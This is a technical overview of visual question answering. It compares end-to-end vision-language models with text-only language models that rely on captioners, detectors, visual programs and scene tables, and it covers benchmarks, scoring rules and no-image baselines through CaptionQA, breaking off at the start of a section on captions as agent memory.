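# Visual question answering with a text language model and separate vision modules: how the systems are built and how they fail

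## The task, the parts of a system, and how answers are scored

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open form of the task, in which a person can ask any question about any photograph and the system answers in natural language. About nine in ten answers in the paper's data were a single word. Two attractions of the task were that it could help people with impaired sight and that a computer can score such short answers.

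There are two main ways to build such a system. The first uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and answers in text. A VLM that answers from its own image encoder, with no outside module, is an end-to-end model. The second way adds perception modules to a text-only language model. These modules are separate models that take an image and return boxes, labels, numbers or text, and the language model works out the answer from what they return.

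Suppose a photograph shows a grey sofa with two black cats and an orange cat on it, and a third black cat on the rug directly in front. The correct answer to "How many black cats are on the sofa?" is two. To work this out, a system has to find the cats, identify their colours, determine which are on the sofa, and count the black ones there.

### What the perception modules return

The outputs below are made up for this photograph, with boxes as left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels.

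| Module | Takes | Returns | Sample output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-vocabulary detector | An image and a noun phrase | Boxes with confidence scores for whatever matches the phrase | For "cat": (120, 200, 250, 330) 0.91; (290, 195, 420, 325) 0.88; (540, 210, 670, 335) 0.90; (400, 400, 540, 530) 0.84 |
| Captioner | An image | A sentence or a paragraph | "Several cats relaxing around a grey sofa." |
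| Text reader (optical character recognition, OCR) | An image | The strings it finds, often with positions | "HOME", on a cushion |
| Depth estimator | An image | A depth map, with one number per pixel | About 0.6 across the sofa and its cats, 0.4 on the rug cat (higher is farther) |
| Image-text matcher | An image or a crop, and a phrase | A similarity score | For "black cat" on the four crops: 0.31, 0.30, 0.17, 0.29 |
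| Small VLM | An image and a question | Text | To "What colour is the cat on the rug?": "black" |

These outputs need further processing before they answer the question. Someone has to choose a cut-off for the detector's confidence, because the detector can count a dark cushion as a fifth cat if the cut-off is too low and miss a half-hidden cat if it is too high. The matcher's scores also need a threshold to separate "black" from "not black". The depth map is raw tool output, meaning what a module returns before anything rewrites it for the language model. For a photograph of 800 by 600 pixels, it holds 480,000 numbers, and a text-only model can do little with them until other software reduces them to a handful.

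### How an end-to-end model works

An end-to-end model gives the language model vectors computed from the image instead of boxes and captions. Its image encoder cuts the photograph into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The language model turns each word of the question into a vector too, but word vectors differ from patch vectors in length and meaning, so a projection converts the patch vectors into a form the language model can use. In the simplest case, the encoder returns $n$ patch vectors of length $d_v$, stacked in a matrix $Z$, and the projection is a learned matrix $W$ of size $d_v \times d$, where $d$ is the length of a word vector. The language model receives the $n$ rows of $ZW$ alongside the question's word vectors and writes its answer as it would after any other input.

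Training on pairs of images and text makes those rows usable. The error in the predicted text passes back through the language model to the projection, and the developers decide which other parts to adjust. In joint training they also adjust the language model and sometimes the encoder. BLIP-2, a 2023 model used as the end-to-end baseline in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023), trains less of the system. Its encoder and language model stay frozen, and only a light bridge between them is trained. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) lists several other arrangements. LLaVA-1.5 projects the encoder's output into the word space of a language model called Vicuna. Fuyu has no separate encoder and projects the image patches directly. Researchers are still studying encoder-free models, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*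 (2026) examines how their training scales.

With these models, the cats' colour, position and number all reach the language model together, as vectors, so nobody has to decide beforehand that colour will matter. But there is no list of boxes to inspect when the answer is wrong. Zhou, Wang and colleagues noted in their survey *From Perception to Cognition* (2025) that most of these models also encode the image once, independently of the question, and do not go back to it while they reason.

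### Four ways to connect a text-only model to an image

In the simplest connection, a captioner or detector produces a fixed description of the image beforehand, and the language model answers from it. A question-agnostic description, written without knowledge of the question, can easily leave out what the question needs. The sample caption above includes cats and a sofa but no colours or count. A question-aware description is written with knowledge of the question, so it can focus on the black cats. Agrawal and colleagues measured the loss from question-agnostic captions using people instead of models. Subjects given the question and a human-written caption scored 57.47% on a sample of 3,000 questions, while subjects who saw the image scored 83.30% on the test set.

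A visual program is code that a language model writes and that calls the modules when it runs. Khandelwal and colleagues give one for a close cousin of the example, counting the black cats in an image: it asks a detector for cats, keeps those that an image-text matcher accepts as black, and returns the length of the list. The sofa adds a couple of steps:

```
sofa  = find("sofa")[0]
cats  = find("cat")
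black = [c for c in cats if matches(c, "black cat")]
return len([c for c in black if overlaps(c, sofa)])
```

On the photograph above, this code returns 3 because the cat on the rug sits in front of the sofa, so its box overlaps the sofa's box. The modules all worked correctly, but the last line is wrong. The language model wrote it from the question alone, before any module had processed the photograph.

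The third option is a conversation between two models, a reasoner that works out the answer and a perceiver that looks at the image. In Khandelwal and colleagues' version, the language model writes one follow-up question at a time, BLIP-2 answers each question separately, and the exchange ends when the language model produces a final answer instead of another question. For the cats, the first question might be how many there are, followed by questions about the colour of each and then about the one on the rug, if an earlier answer has mentioned the rug.

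With step-by-step tool calls, the language model calls one module and reads the result before choosing the next call. This needs a harness, the software around the model that offers it tools, passes their results back and stores them. Zhou and colleagues describe the general pattern as a loop of observing, thinking and verifying. A model working this way could notice that one cat's box reaches well below the others, call the depth estimator, and drop that cat from the count, but it might not.

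These designs overlap. A visual program can call a small VLM, and a conversation can start with a fixed description. They differ in how much the language model can still change its approach after it receives information from the image.

### The benchmarks

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) tests multi-step reasoning while keeping recognition easy. It has 100,000 rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and about a million generated questions. Each question comes with a program, such as `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`, that yields the correct answer when run on the true description of the scene. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applies much the same idea to real photographs. Its compositional questions, such as "What colour is the apple on the white table?", were generated from human annotations of objects, attributes and relations.

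VQAv2 covers everyday recognition and counting, and its answers are harder to guess from the question's wording than those in the original VQA data. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) asked workers to find a second, similar image with a different answer for each question. The workers found none for 22% of the questions. Some questions, such as "What color is the banana?", are hard to balance in this way. The black-cats question would fit in either VQAv2 or GQA.

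OK-VQA (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a system can use facts from outside the image. One example shows a teddy bear and asks which American president is connected with the toy. A-OKVQA (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022) shifts the focus from looking up facts towards commonsense reasoning about the scene. Its roughly 25,000 questions allow both multiple-choice and free-form answers.

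MMMU contains 11,500 college-level questions across 30 subjects, with images that include charts, chemical structures and sheet music. A score depends on both perception and knowledge. When Yue and colleagues examined 150 errors by OpenAI's GPT-4V in 2023, they attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests the same subjects but makes correct guesses less likely. It drops questions that text-only models could answer, raises the usual number of options from four to ten, and adds a setting where the question appears only inside a screenshot or photo.

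*BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests perception that is hard to put into words. It has 14 tasks, most of which people solve at a glance, such as judging which of two marked points is closer to the camera. Fu, Hu and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did well on older benchmarks when given a caption in place of the image, so they chose tasks that a detailed caption would not be enough to solve.

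### Scoring the answers

Exact-match scoring compares strings. The rule from Agrawal and colleagues, which VQAv2, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA also use, relies on ten human answers per question:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

Before comparing answers, the original script lowercases them, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. It then averages the scores obtained by leaving out each of the ten people in turn, which makes machine scores comparable with human ones. An answer therefore scores 0.3 if one person gave it, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did, and 1 if four or more did.

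The rule can reject correct answers and reward wrong ones. "Two." becomes "2" and matches, but "Two cats" becomes "2 cats", which probably nobody typed, so it scores zero. If three of the ten people carelessly counted the cat on the rug, the wrong answer "3" earns 0.9. GQA has a single reference answer per question, so even a harmless synonym scores zero there. The rule also favours models that have learned to answer in a word or two over general language models that tend to write sentences, which matters when the two kinds are compared.

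Multiple choice avoids the problem of phrasing, but systems can get answers right by guessing. On BLINK, where many tasks have only two options, random guessing scores about 38%, so a score of 50% is only about 12 points above chance. Systems that produce free text also need an extra step to match that text to an option, and this step can pick the correct option even when the system didn't reach that answer.

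The alternative is to use a language model as the judge. Khandelwal and colleagues gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, the question, the reference answers and the candidate answer, asked whether the candidate was correct, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The judge could accept "riding a horse" where the references were variants of "horseback riding". In a small sample of cases where the judge and string matching disagreed, the researchers agreed with the judge 93% of the time. The choice of metric can change which system ranks higher. On A-OKVQA's free-form answers, ViperGPT, a system that writes visual programs, beat BLIP-2 by 39.5 to 31.8 under string matching but trailed it by 61.7 to 63.5 under the judge.

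That is a good argument against string matching for long answers, but it is weaker support for trusting any particular judge, because the 93% comes from the researchers' own reading of a few dozen cases, with one judge and one prompt. A judge of this kind also never receives the image, so it cannot detect a wrong reference answer. A vague reply such as "a couple" may or may not pass.

### The no-image baseline

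The no-image baseline is the score a model gets from the question text alone. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a paper on a Polish vision-language benchmark, describes a clean way to measure it by removing the image and keeping the prompt and scoring rules the same.

Early results show why systems should also be tested without the image. Goyal and colleagues found that "2" was the right answer to 39% of questions beginning "How many" in the original VQA dataset, so a system that always replied "2" would get those right without using the image. Agrawal and colleagues found that people who answered without the image scored 40.81%, while a neural network without the image scored 50.39%, presumably because it had trained on the dataset and learned which answers were common. Balancing the images helped only somewhat. The language-only model of Goyal and colleagues fell from 48.21% on the old data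 to 43.01% on VQAv2. On GQA, the language-only score was 42.1%.

Marino and colleagues reported that a small network from 2019 scored 14.93% on OK-VQA without seeing the images. A current language model has far more knowledge to guess with, and hardly needs the photograph to connect a stuffed animal and an American president. No-image baselines depend on the model used, so old ones can underestimate how well current models answer without the image.

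Refusals also distort the figure. A model that replies that it cannot see any image gets zero, which makes the benchmark look more dependent on vision than it is. When Yue and colleagues filtered MMMU, they addressed this by requiring the models to answer even without the image. They ran four text-only models ten times on each question, counted a question as answerable by a model if it got the question right more than five times, and removed every question that at least three of the models could answer.

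Testing a model with a blank image can reveal biases that a test with no image would miss. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a blank picture and told it to imagine the contents. For objects, it named common things such as people and cars. For depth, they told it to imagine an indoor scene and choose which of two marked rectangles was farther away. It consistently placed the top right corner, where the ceiling would be, at the greater depth. Several of its depth predictions on real photographs showed the same bias towards a distant ceiling.

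Newer benchmarks can be harder to answer without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost between 34 and 61 percentage points on the basic questions when the image was removed. The test was not run on proprietary models. For a text-only model with perception modules, the matching control is to withhold the modules' output and keep everything else the same. A large drop then shows that the system relies on that output, but not that the output is correct or that the system uses it well. In the cat example, the visual program uses the photograph at every step and wrongly returns 3, while the blind guess of 2 is correct.

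## NS-VQA, 2018: turning a scene into a table and running a program on it

Researchers were answering visual questions with small programs well before language models could write them. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method in which a parser builds a network for each question from small reusable parts called modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one `attend` module makes a heatmap of the red regions and another makes a heatmap of the circles. A `re-attend` module shifts the second heatmap upwards, a `combine` module intersects the two, and a `measure` module turns the result into yes or no. On synthetic questions about coloured shapes, the system scored 90.6%, compared with 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. On photographs from the original VQA data, the modules alone scored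 42.7%, below the 48.8% of a network that read only the question. Combining the modules with a question-only network of that kind raised the score to 54.8%.

Training adjusted all the modules at once, using only the final answers, so a module labelled `cat` would learn to find cats only if that improved the answers. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules did what their names suggested by comparing the boxes each module selected with boxes drawn by annotators. Their network judged 71.2% of statements about pairs of photographs correctly, but its modules' agreement with the annotators was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the F1 score, which combines precision and recall). The available boxes would have allowed 0.89. One cause was a flexible counting module that had access to the image features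 and so could find objects itself. Another was the word vectors. In "red car", the vector for "car" can also encode "red", so `find` may select only red cars, making `filter` redundant. Changing the counting module and the word vectors, and pretraining some modules on labelled boxes, raised agreement to 0.47 but lowered accuracy to 68.7%.

### The table and the program

NS-VQA, from *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018), avoids this problem because it does not learn the reasoning steps. Neural networks turn the image into a table and the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the table.

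The scene parser builds the table in two steps. A detector outlines each object and labels its shape, colour, size and material, and the parser drops any object whose confidence is below 0.9. A further network then takes each outlined object together with the whole image and estimates its position in three dimensions. For an invented CLEVR scene, the result might look like this, with larger depths farther from the camera:

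| Object | Shape | Colour | Size | Material | Left-right | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube | red | large | metal | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | cylinder | blue | small | rubber | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | cylinder | green | small | metal | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | cube | red | small | rubber | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | cylinder | yellow | large | rubber | −1.0 | 1.5 |

The question parser is a small recurrent network that translates the question into a sequence of function names. For "What colour is the rubber cylinder behind the large cube?", the executor would run these functions in order, each on the output of the one before:

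| Function | Output |
|---|---|
| `scene` | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| `filter_size[large]` | 1, 5 |
| `filter_shape[cube]` | 1 |
| `unique` | object 1 |
| `relate_behind` | 2, 3, 4 |
| `filter_material[rubber]` | 2, 4 |
| `filter_shape[cylinder]` | 2 |
| `unique` | object 2 |
| `query_color` | blue |

Without "large" in the question, there would be two cubes to choose from, and without "rubber", the green cylinder would also match. If the answer is wrong, a person can read the output of each step to find where the error occurred. If a function receives the wrong type of input, the executor raises an error flag and the system picks a random answer from the possible outputs of the last function.

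### What it scored, and what it needed

NS-VQA answered 99.8% of CLEVR's questions correctly, while people scored 92.6%. It needed 270 annotated programs, three for each of the 90 templates behind CLEVR's questions. With 180 programs it scored 89.5%, and with 90 it scored 74.4%. An earlier module network reached 96.9% after training on about 700,000 programs.

Besides the 270 annotated programs, NS-VQA used 4,000 generated images with every object outlined and labelled to train the scene parser, and a much larger set of questions with answers to train the question parser further. In this later stage, the question parser samples a program, the executor runs it, and the parser gets a reward only if the answer is right. The annotated programs matter because a parser that starts from nothing almost never samples a program that works. In *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning*, Li, Huang and colleagues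 (2020) trained a version of NS-VQA without any annotated programs, and it reached 12.5%. When they added a grammar that ruled out invalid programs, it reached 96.9% with the same kind of training. Searching for a correction to each failed program and training on it raised this to 100%.

Yi and colleagues also tested the system outside the standard CLEVR data, where it did less well:

- **Questions written by people about CLEVR images.** Accuracy was 67.8% with 500 annotated CLEVR programs. Raising the number to 18,000 did not help (67.0%), presumably because more programs from the same templates taught the parser little about how people phrase things.
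- **New combinations of colour and shape.** After training on images where cubes and cylinders came in separate sets of colours, the system scored 99.8% on similar images and 63.9% when the colours were swapped. The scene parser had learned to tell shape from colour. A shape recogniser that saw only greyscale images brought the second score up to 98.4%, with no change to the program side.
- **Scenes from the video game Minecraft.** With 12 kinds of object and 500 annotated programs, accuracy was 87.3%. Most of the errors came from objects that others partly hid.

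In the last two cases the reasoning code was fine and the table was wrong. None of these tests used photographs.

### Learning the concepts from answers

Labelling every object in thousands of images is easy when a computer draws the images and expensive otherwise. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, removed the attribute labels and the annotated programs, and trained on images with questions and answers. Their system, NS-CL, keeps a vector for each object instead of a row of labels, and it learns another vector for each concept, such as "cube" or "red". The probability that object $o_i$ is a cube depends on how closely the two vectors match:

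$$\Pr[o_i \text{ is a cube}] = \sigma\left(\frac{\langle u^{\text{shape}}(o_i),\, v^{\text{cube}}\rangle - \gamma}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $u^{\text{shape}}$ is a learned function that extracts shape information from the object's vector, $v^{\text{cube}}$ is the concept's vector, and the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. The constants $\gamma$ and $\tau$ shift and scale that similarity, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

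The executor then works with probabilities instead of lists. Filtering the five objects above for "red" might give 0.95, 0.04, 0.05, 0.93 and 0.03, and `Count` adds these up to 2.00. Because this is smooth arithmetic, training can pass an error in the answer back through the program to adjust the concept vectors, which NS-VQA's executor does not allow. It takes many questions about different scenes to work out which object's score was wrong, because a single count gives only the total. This is probably why the order of training mattered so much. NS-CL began with short questions about scenes of three objects or fewer and worked up to scenes of ten. Without the gradual increase in objects, its perception stayed at about chance.

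NS-CL scored 98.9% on CLEVR after training on less than a tenth of the images. MAC, a network without an explicit program, fell to 67.3% when trained on only a tenth. In Minecraft, NS-CL scored 93.3% and NS-VQA scored 87.7%. NS-VQA's training there had suffered because badly placed boxes gave its scene parser wrong labels. NS-CL still needed 4,000 images with boxes to train its detector, and its designers supplied the operations and the list of words that count as concepts.

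Mao and colleagues tried NS-CL on photographs, using a subset of the original VQA questions with 18 candidate answers each. It did about as well as MAC and a simple baseline network. In one of their examples, it gave the right answer even though it had picked out a dish instead of the cake the question was about.

### Why CLEVR suits a table

CLEVR has three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes, so there are 96 possible kinds of object. Its question templates cover only those properties, positions, and counts and comparisons of them. A correct table is therefore enough to answer every possible question in the dataset without the image. CLEVR meets the closed-vocabulary condition, which is that the designers can list in advance every object, attribute and relation that a question might need, and the perception modules can recognise all of them.

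The photograph of the cats on the sofa does not meet that condition. NS-VQA's table can record "black" in its colour column, but the executor has no function for "on". CLEVR's relations, such as "behind" and "left of", can be computed by comparing coordinates, but "on", "holding" and "wearing" have no such simple rule. In 2021, *Understanding the Role of Scene Graphs in Visual Question Answering* examined this problem using scene graphs, which record a scene's objects and attributes as nodes and the relations between them as edges. It found that automatically generated graphs had most of the attributes in the human-made ones but typically shared only one or two relations with them.

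Attributes are also a problem, because no table can have a column for every one. A chair can be broken, folded, wet or antique, and the program can't use a property that has no column. Adding columns helps only if a detector can fill them in. In *Calibrating Concepts and Operations*, Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2021) trained a detector with 1,313 object names and 622 attributes. Even for objects it had located correctly, it ranked the right attribute about 17th out of 622 on average.

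Some things in a scene have no clear edge. Hudson and Manning count grass and clouds as objects in GQA's scene graphs, but people could disagree about where one cloud stops and the next begins. Subramanian and colleagues found that modules scored poorly on water, grass and ground, partly because annotators had trouble drawing boxes around them. Human-made graphs also leave things out. When *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) used GQA's graphs to produce altered questions, people scored 4 percentage points lower on them than on the originals, and 3.5 of those points came from mismatches between the graph and the image, such as missing objects.

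### The results on photographs

GQA gives the clearest measurement because it has both human-made scene graphs and a correct program for each question, so researchers can hold the program fixed and change only the source of the table. Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues did this in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (2020) with a system based on formal logic, and Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did it with their modified version of NS-CL. All the scores below use the correct programs, but not all come from the same part of the dataset.

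| System | Source of the scene information | GQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic system, Amizadeh and colleagues | Human-made scene graphs | 96% |
| Logic system, Amizadeh and colleagues | Object detector | 51.9% |
| NS-CL, adapted to GQA | Object detector | 47.0% |
| Modified NS-CL | Object detector | 56.1% |
| Modified NS-CL | Human-made scene graphs | 89.6% |

NS-CL fell from 98.9% on CLEVR to 47.0% on photographs, about five points above GQA's language-only score. The 96% is unsurprising, since GQA's questions were generated from those same scene graphs and a correct program should nearly always recover the answer. But it does show that the logic was not at fault when the score dropped to 51.9%. Better question parsing would not have helped much either. When Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced the correct programs with predicted ones, a parser that got 91% of programs exactly right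 gave almost the same accuracy as one that got 85% right.

Strict programs also make the effects of weak perception worse. The logic system multiplies probabilities when it filters, so if a detector gives an object 0.9 for "chair", 0.8 for "wooden" and 0.3 for "broken", the object's score for "broken wooden chair" is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \approx 0.22$. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program finds no such chair. Yet if the room has only one chair, a question about what is behind the broken wooden chair can be answered without either adjective. GQA has many questions like this. Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues removed every optional attribute and relation from the test questions, which changed 59% of them, and accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. Their main improvement was to let the system learn how much weight to give each step and how common each concept is. This closed part of the gap with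 networks that worked on image features without a symbolic table, but on GQA's official test their system scored 56.4%, against 60.3% and 63.2% for two such networks of the time.

Generated scene graphs were still a weak point in 2024. *Find The Gap* (2024) describes a system that retrieves facts from a scene graph and an outside knowledge base. Its retrieval accuracy dropped from 60% to about 19% when generated graphs replaced human-made ones. More recent graphs can be much more accurate. *Scene Graph Thinking* (2026), which uses scene graphs in the reasoning of multimodal language models, reports that 94.5% of the nodes and 92.9% of the edges in its graphs were correct. But an accurate graph can still lack the fact a question asks about. The system in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) keeps the symbolic executor but drops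 the complete table. It reads the question first and extracts only the relevant parts of the scene, much as VisProg (2022) and ViperGPT (2023) did with programs written by large language models.

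## Captions in place of the image: from PICa to CaptionQA

A caption can mention a broken chair or a cat on a sofa, whereas a table with a fixed vocabulary, like NS-VQA's, can record these only if someone has made columns for them. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, used captions to connect photographs to GPT-3, a text-only language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Their system, PICa, runs a captioner on the image and puts the caption into GPT-3's prompt along with the question. GPT-3 needs no further training.

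The prompt opens with an instruction to answer from the context, followed by up to 16 worked examples, each with a caption, a question and an answer. The caption and question for the new image come last, and GPT-3 fills in the answer. In one example, the caption describes people with umbrellas in a snowy parking lot, and the question is about the warmest temperature at which such weather can happen. The caption mentions the snow but not the temperature, so GPT-3 has to supply the answer, 32 degrees Fahrenheit.

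The full version of PICa chooses worked examples whose questions and images resemble the new question and image. It also prompts GPT-3 five times, with different examples each time, and keeps the answer with the highest probability. On OK-VQA, where questions need outside knowledge, it scored 48.0%. The best earlier system, which was trained on the whole OK-VQA training set, scored 39.4%.

Changing what GPT-3 received about the image gave these scores:

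| Description of the image | OK-VQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.1% |
| List of tags from a tagging service | 44.6% |
| Caption from a captioner | 46.9% |
| Caption and tags | 48.0% |
| One human-written caption | 48.7% |
| Five human-written captions | 53.3% |

With worked examples but no image, GPT-3 reached more than half of PICa's score. The rest depended on how much the description covered, and captions from five people helped more than a caption from one, presumably because they mentioned different things. With a caption and tags but no examples, PICa scored only 17.1%, well below GPT-3's score with examples alone. One likely reason is that examples teach GPT-3 to give the short answers that exact-match scoring accepts.

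VQAv2 has more questions about visible details, and PICa scored 56.1% on it, compared with 73.8% for a model trained on image features. Five human-written captions raised PICa's score only to 59.7%. Some of its correct answers were guesses. It correctly answered "white" when asked the colour of bedroom walls that the caption did not describe, but it answered "black" for a snowboarder's red jacket that was also missing from the caption.

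### What a caption loses

The jacket is an instance of a general limit. Fix a question, and let $X$ be the image, $A$ the answer and $C$ a caption that a captioner produces from $X$ without the question. The captioner has no access to the answer except through the image, so $A \to X \to C$ is a Markov chain, and the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(A;C) \le I(A;X).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The caption can't carry more information about the answer than the image does, and it carries as much only when it keeps everything in the image that is relevant to the answer.

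The caption of the earlier cat photograph, "Several cats relaxing around a grey sofa," answers the question "What colour is the sofa?" but may not help at all with "How many black cats are on the sofa?" If zero, one, two and three black cats on the sofa are equally common among all the photographs that would get this caption, the image provides 2 bits of information by determining which of the four answers is correct. The caption is the same in all four cases, so it provides none of that information, and any language model that answers from it will be right at most a quarter of the time, however capable the model is.

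The inequality holds for question-aware descriptions as well, since these also come from the image once the question is fixed. Their advantage is that they have less to cover. If $m$ questions about an image have independent answers $A_1, \dots, A_m$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} I(A_i;C) \le I(A_1,\dots,A_m;C) \le H(C),$$

where $H(C)$ is the entropy of the caption, which its length limits. A question-agnostic caption has to divide this capacity among all the questions anyone might ask. A question-aware one can use it all for a single answer, and in the cat example 2 bits are enough.

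None of this shows how large the loss is in practice. The inequality also concerns the information present, which a model may fail to use. A VLM can misread a number in a chart, while a good caption states it outright. So a system can do better with captions than with pixels without violating the inequality.

### Describing the image for the question

*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) measured how much it helps to tailor the image description to the question. A VLM describes the image, and a separate reasoner answers from the description. The generic instruction asks the VLM to describe scenes, objects, relationships, locations and any visible text. In the question-aware version, the reasoner first reads the question and tells the VLM what to attend to, without passing on the question itself. For a question about where a baseball catcher is relative to home plate, the reasoner adds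 the phrase "the spatial arrangement of the objects".

They tested 15 VLMs on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions selected because they need the image, with GPT-3.5 as the reasoner. The added phrase raised every VLM's overall score by 0.6 to 6.1 points. With GPT-4o's descriptions, the overall score rose from 48.4% to 54.5%. The gain was 10 points on fine-grained perception but only 3.2 on coarse perception, such as recognising the main scene. That fits the argument above, because a generic description usually includes the main scene.

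The phrase helps only if the VLM follows it. When asked to attend to the length, texture and colour of a man's hair, one model with 7 billion parameters described his shirt and trousers, while a model from the same family with a larger language component described the hair.

A better language model can improve the answers only by making better use of what the description contains. With GPT-4o's descriptions, replacing GPT-3.5 with the open model Llama 3 70B raised accuracy from 54.7% to 59.3%. Accuracy stayed at 38.5% after the same replacement when the descriptions came from the much weaker LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

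Qiao and colleagues also used GPT-4o in both roles. It scored 61% on MMStar this way, only slightly below its 61.6% end to end. The descriptions may still have been incomplete, since reasoning from written text may have helped GPT-4o answer some questions while missing details caused errors on others.

For small VLMs, the gain in reasoning was often larger than the loss in perception. In one puzzle, a grid contained 4, 5, 7, 10, 14, 19, 25, 32 and a question mark. The small VLM MiniCPM-V-2 alone answered 10. But its description listed all the numbers correctly, and from that GPT-3.5 worked out that the differences grow by one each time and answered 40. This puzzle strongly favours captions, because a list of eight numbers is easy to put into text. On MMStar, a captioner of about 2 billion parameters scored 43.3% with GPT-3.5 as the reasoner, compared with 34.5% for an end-to-end model of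 the same size.

### CaptionQA: one caption, fifty questions

*Prism* scores each description on one question, but a stored caption may be needed for many. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this case, with 33,027 multiple-choice questions on 657 images, about 50 per image. The images are everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and embodied scenes. The embodied scenes come from sources such as robot recordings, head-mounted cameras and indoor scans.

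Experts first listed the kinds of information that each type of image should provide, divided into 69 subcategories. Three OpenAI models then wrote questions for each subcategory. To remove questions that could be answered without the image, the researchers had the text-only model Qwen2.5-72B try each one ten times and dropped those it answered correctly at a rate above a cutoff set slightly higher than chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the remaining questions from the images. Questions went into the benchmark if both models agreed with the proposed answer, and people corrected or discarded the rest.

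In the test itself, a VLM writes a caption without knowing the questions, and Qwen2.5-72B answers from that caption alone. Except on yes/no questions, the options include "Cannot answer from the caption." With an empty caption, Qwen2.5-72B chose this option 92.6% of the time, so it seldom invented an answer. Each question gets a score $s$:

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for the correct option} \\ 0 & \text{for a wrong option} \\ \frac{1}{K} + 0.05 & \text{for "Cannot answer"} \end{cases}$$

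where $K$ is the number of ordinary options. With four of these, abstaining earns 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that random guessing earns on average. A caption that omits a detail therefore costs less than one that gets it wrong. The rule also puts a high floor under the scores. A useless caption would still earn about 30% on four-option questions if the reasoner always abstained, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the caption answered half the questions.

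To measure the loss, Yang, Liu and colleagues had the VLMs answer the same questions directly from the images. GPT-5 got close to 98% right. With captions instead of images, strong proprietary models scored between 9.2 and 16.4 percentage points lower, and open models between 11 and 32.4 points lower. The table gives the loss for five of the seven models. The last column is the average over the four kinds of image.

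| Captioner | Photographs | Documents | Shopping pages | Embodied scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

Every model lost the most accuracy on embodied scenes, and most lost little on shopping pages, where much of the useful content is already text. A model's accuracy on images poorly predicted how useful its captions were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when Qwen2.5-72B answered from their captions.

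Some of these losses could come from Qwen2.5-72B misreading a good caption rather than from information missing from the caption, because the VLM answers from the image and Qwen2.5-72B answers from the caption. The selection of questions probably also raises the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the image condition, and so makes their losses look larger, because questions they both got right entered the benchmark without further review. The selection can't explain why LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which had no part in it, lost three times as much as GPT-5.

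Longer captions helped up to a point. Very short captions averaged 21 words. The instruction "Describe this image in detail" brought the average to 317 words, still only about six per question, and raised scores by about 34 points. Asking for a very long caption increased the average to 471 words but added just 0.35 points.

The gains also differed by subject. Replacing short captions with detailed ones added 41 to 56 points for document structure and the text on shopping pages, but only 6 to 34 for categories in embodied scenes. Yang, Liu and colleagues interpret this as two different problems. The VLM captures the information in documents but can't fit it in a short caption, whereas even its long captions of embodied scenes lack details about the activity and its context.

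Giving the models a list of the kinds of information to include mostly lowered scores, even though such a list is a step towards knowing the questions. Compared with asking for a very long caption, it reduced scores in 23 of the 25 top-level categories, by 10.8 points on average. The models tended to write a brief entry under each heading. *Prism*, by contrast, gave the VLM one specific thing to look for.

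### Captions as an agent's memory

Some systems have to write the caption before the question exists. An AI agent that works for hours may store what it has seen as text and need a detail much later. In November 2026, Kim, Min and Jung tested this in *Read Before You Use* with questions about an agent's past activity. They first replaced the images in the agent's stored memory with the dataset's reference captions, and kept only the cases where OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged that the memory contained enough evidence for the answer. Then they used model-written captions instead and repeated the judgement.

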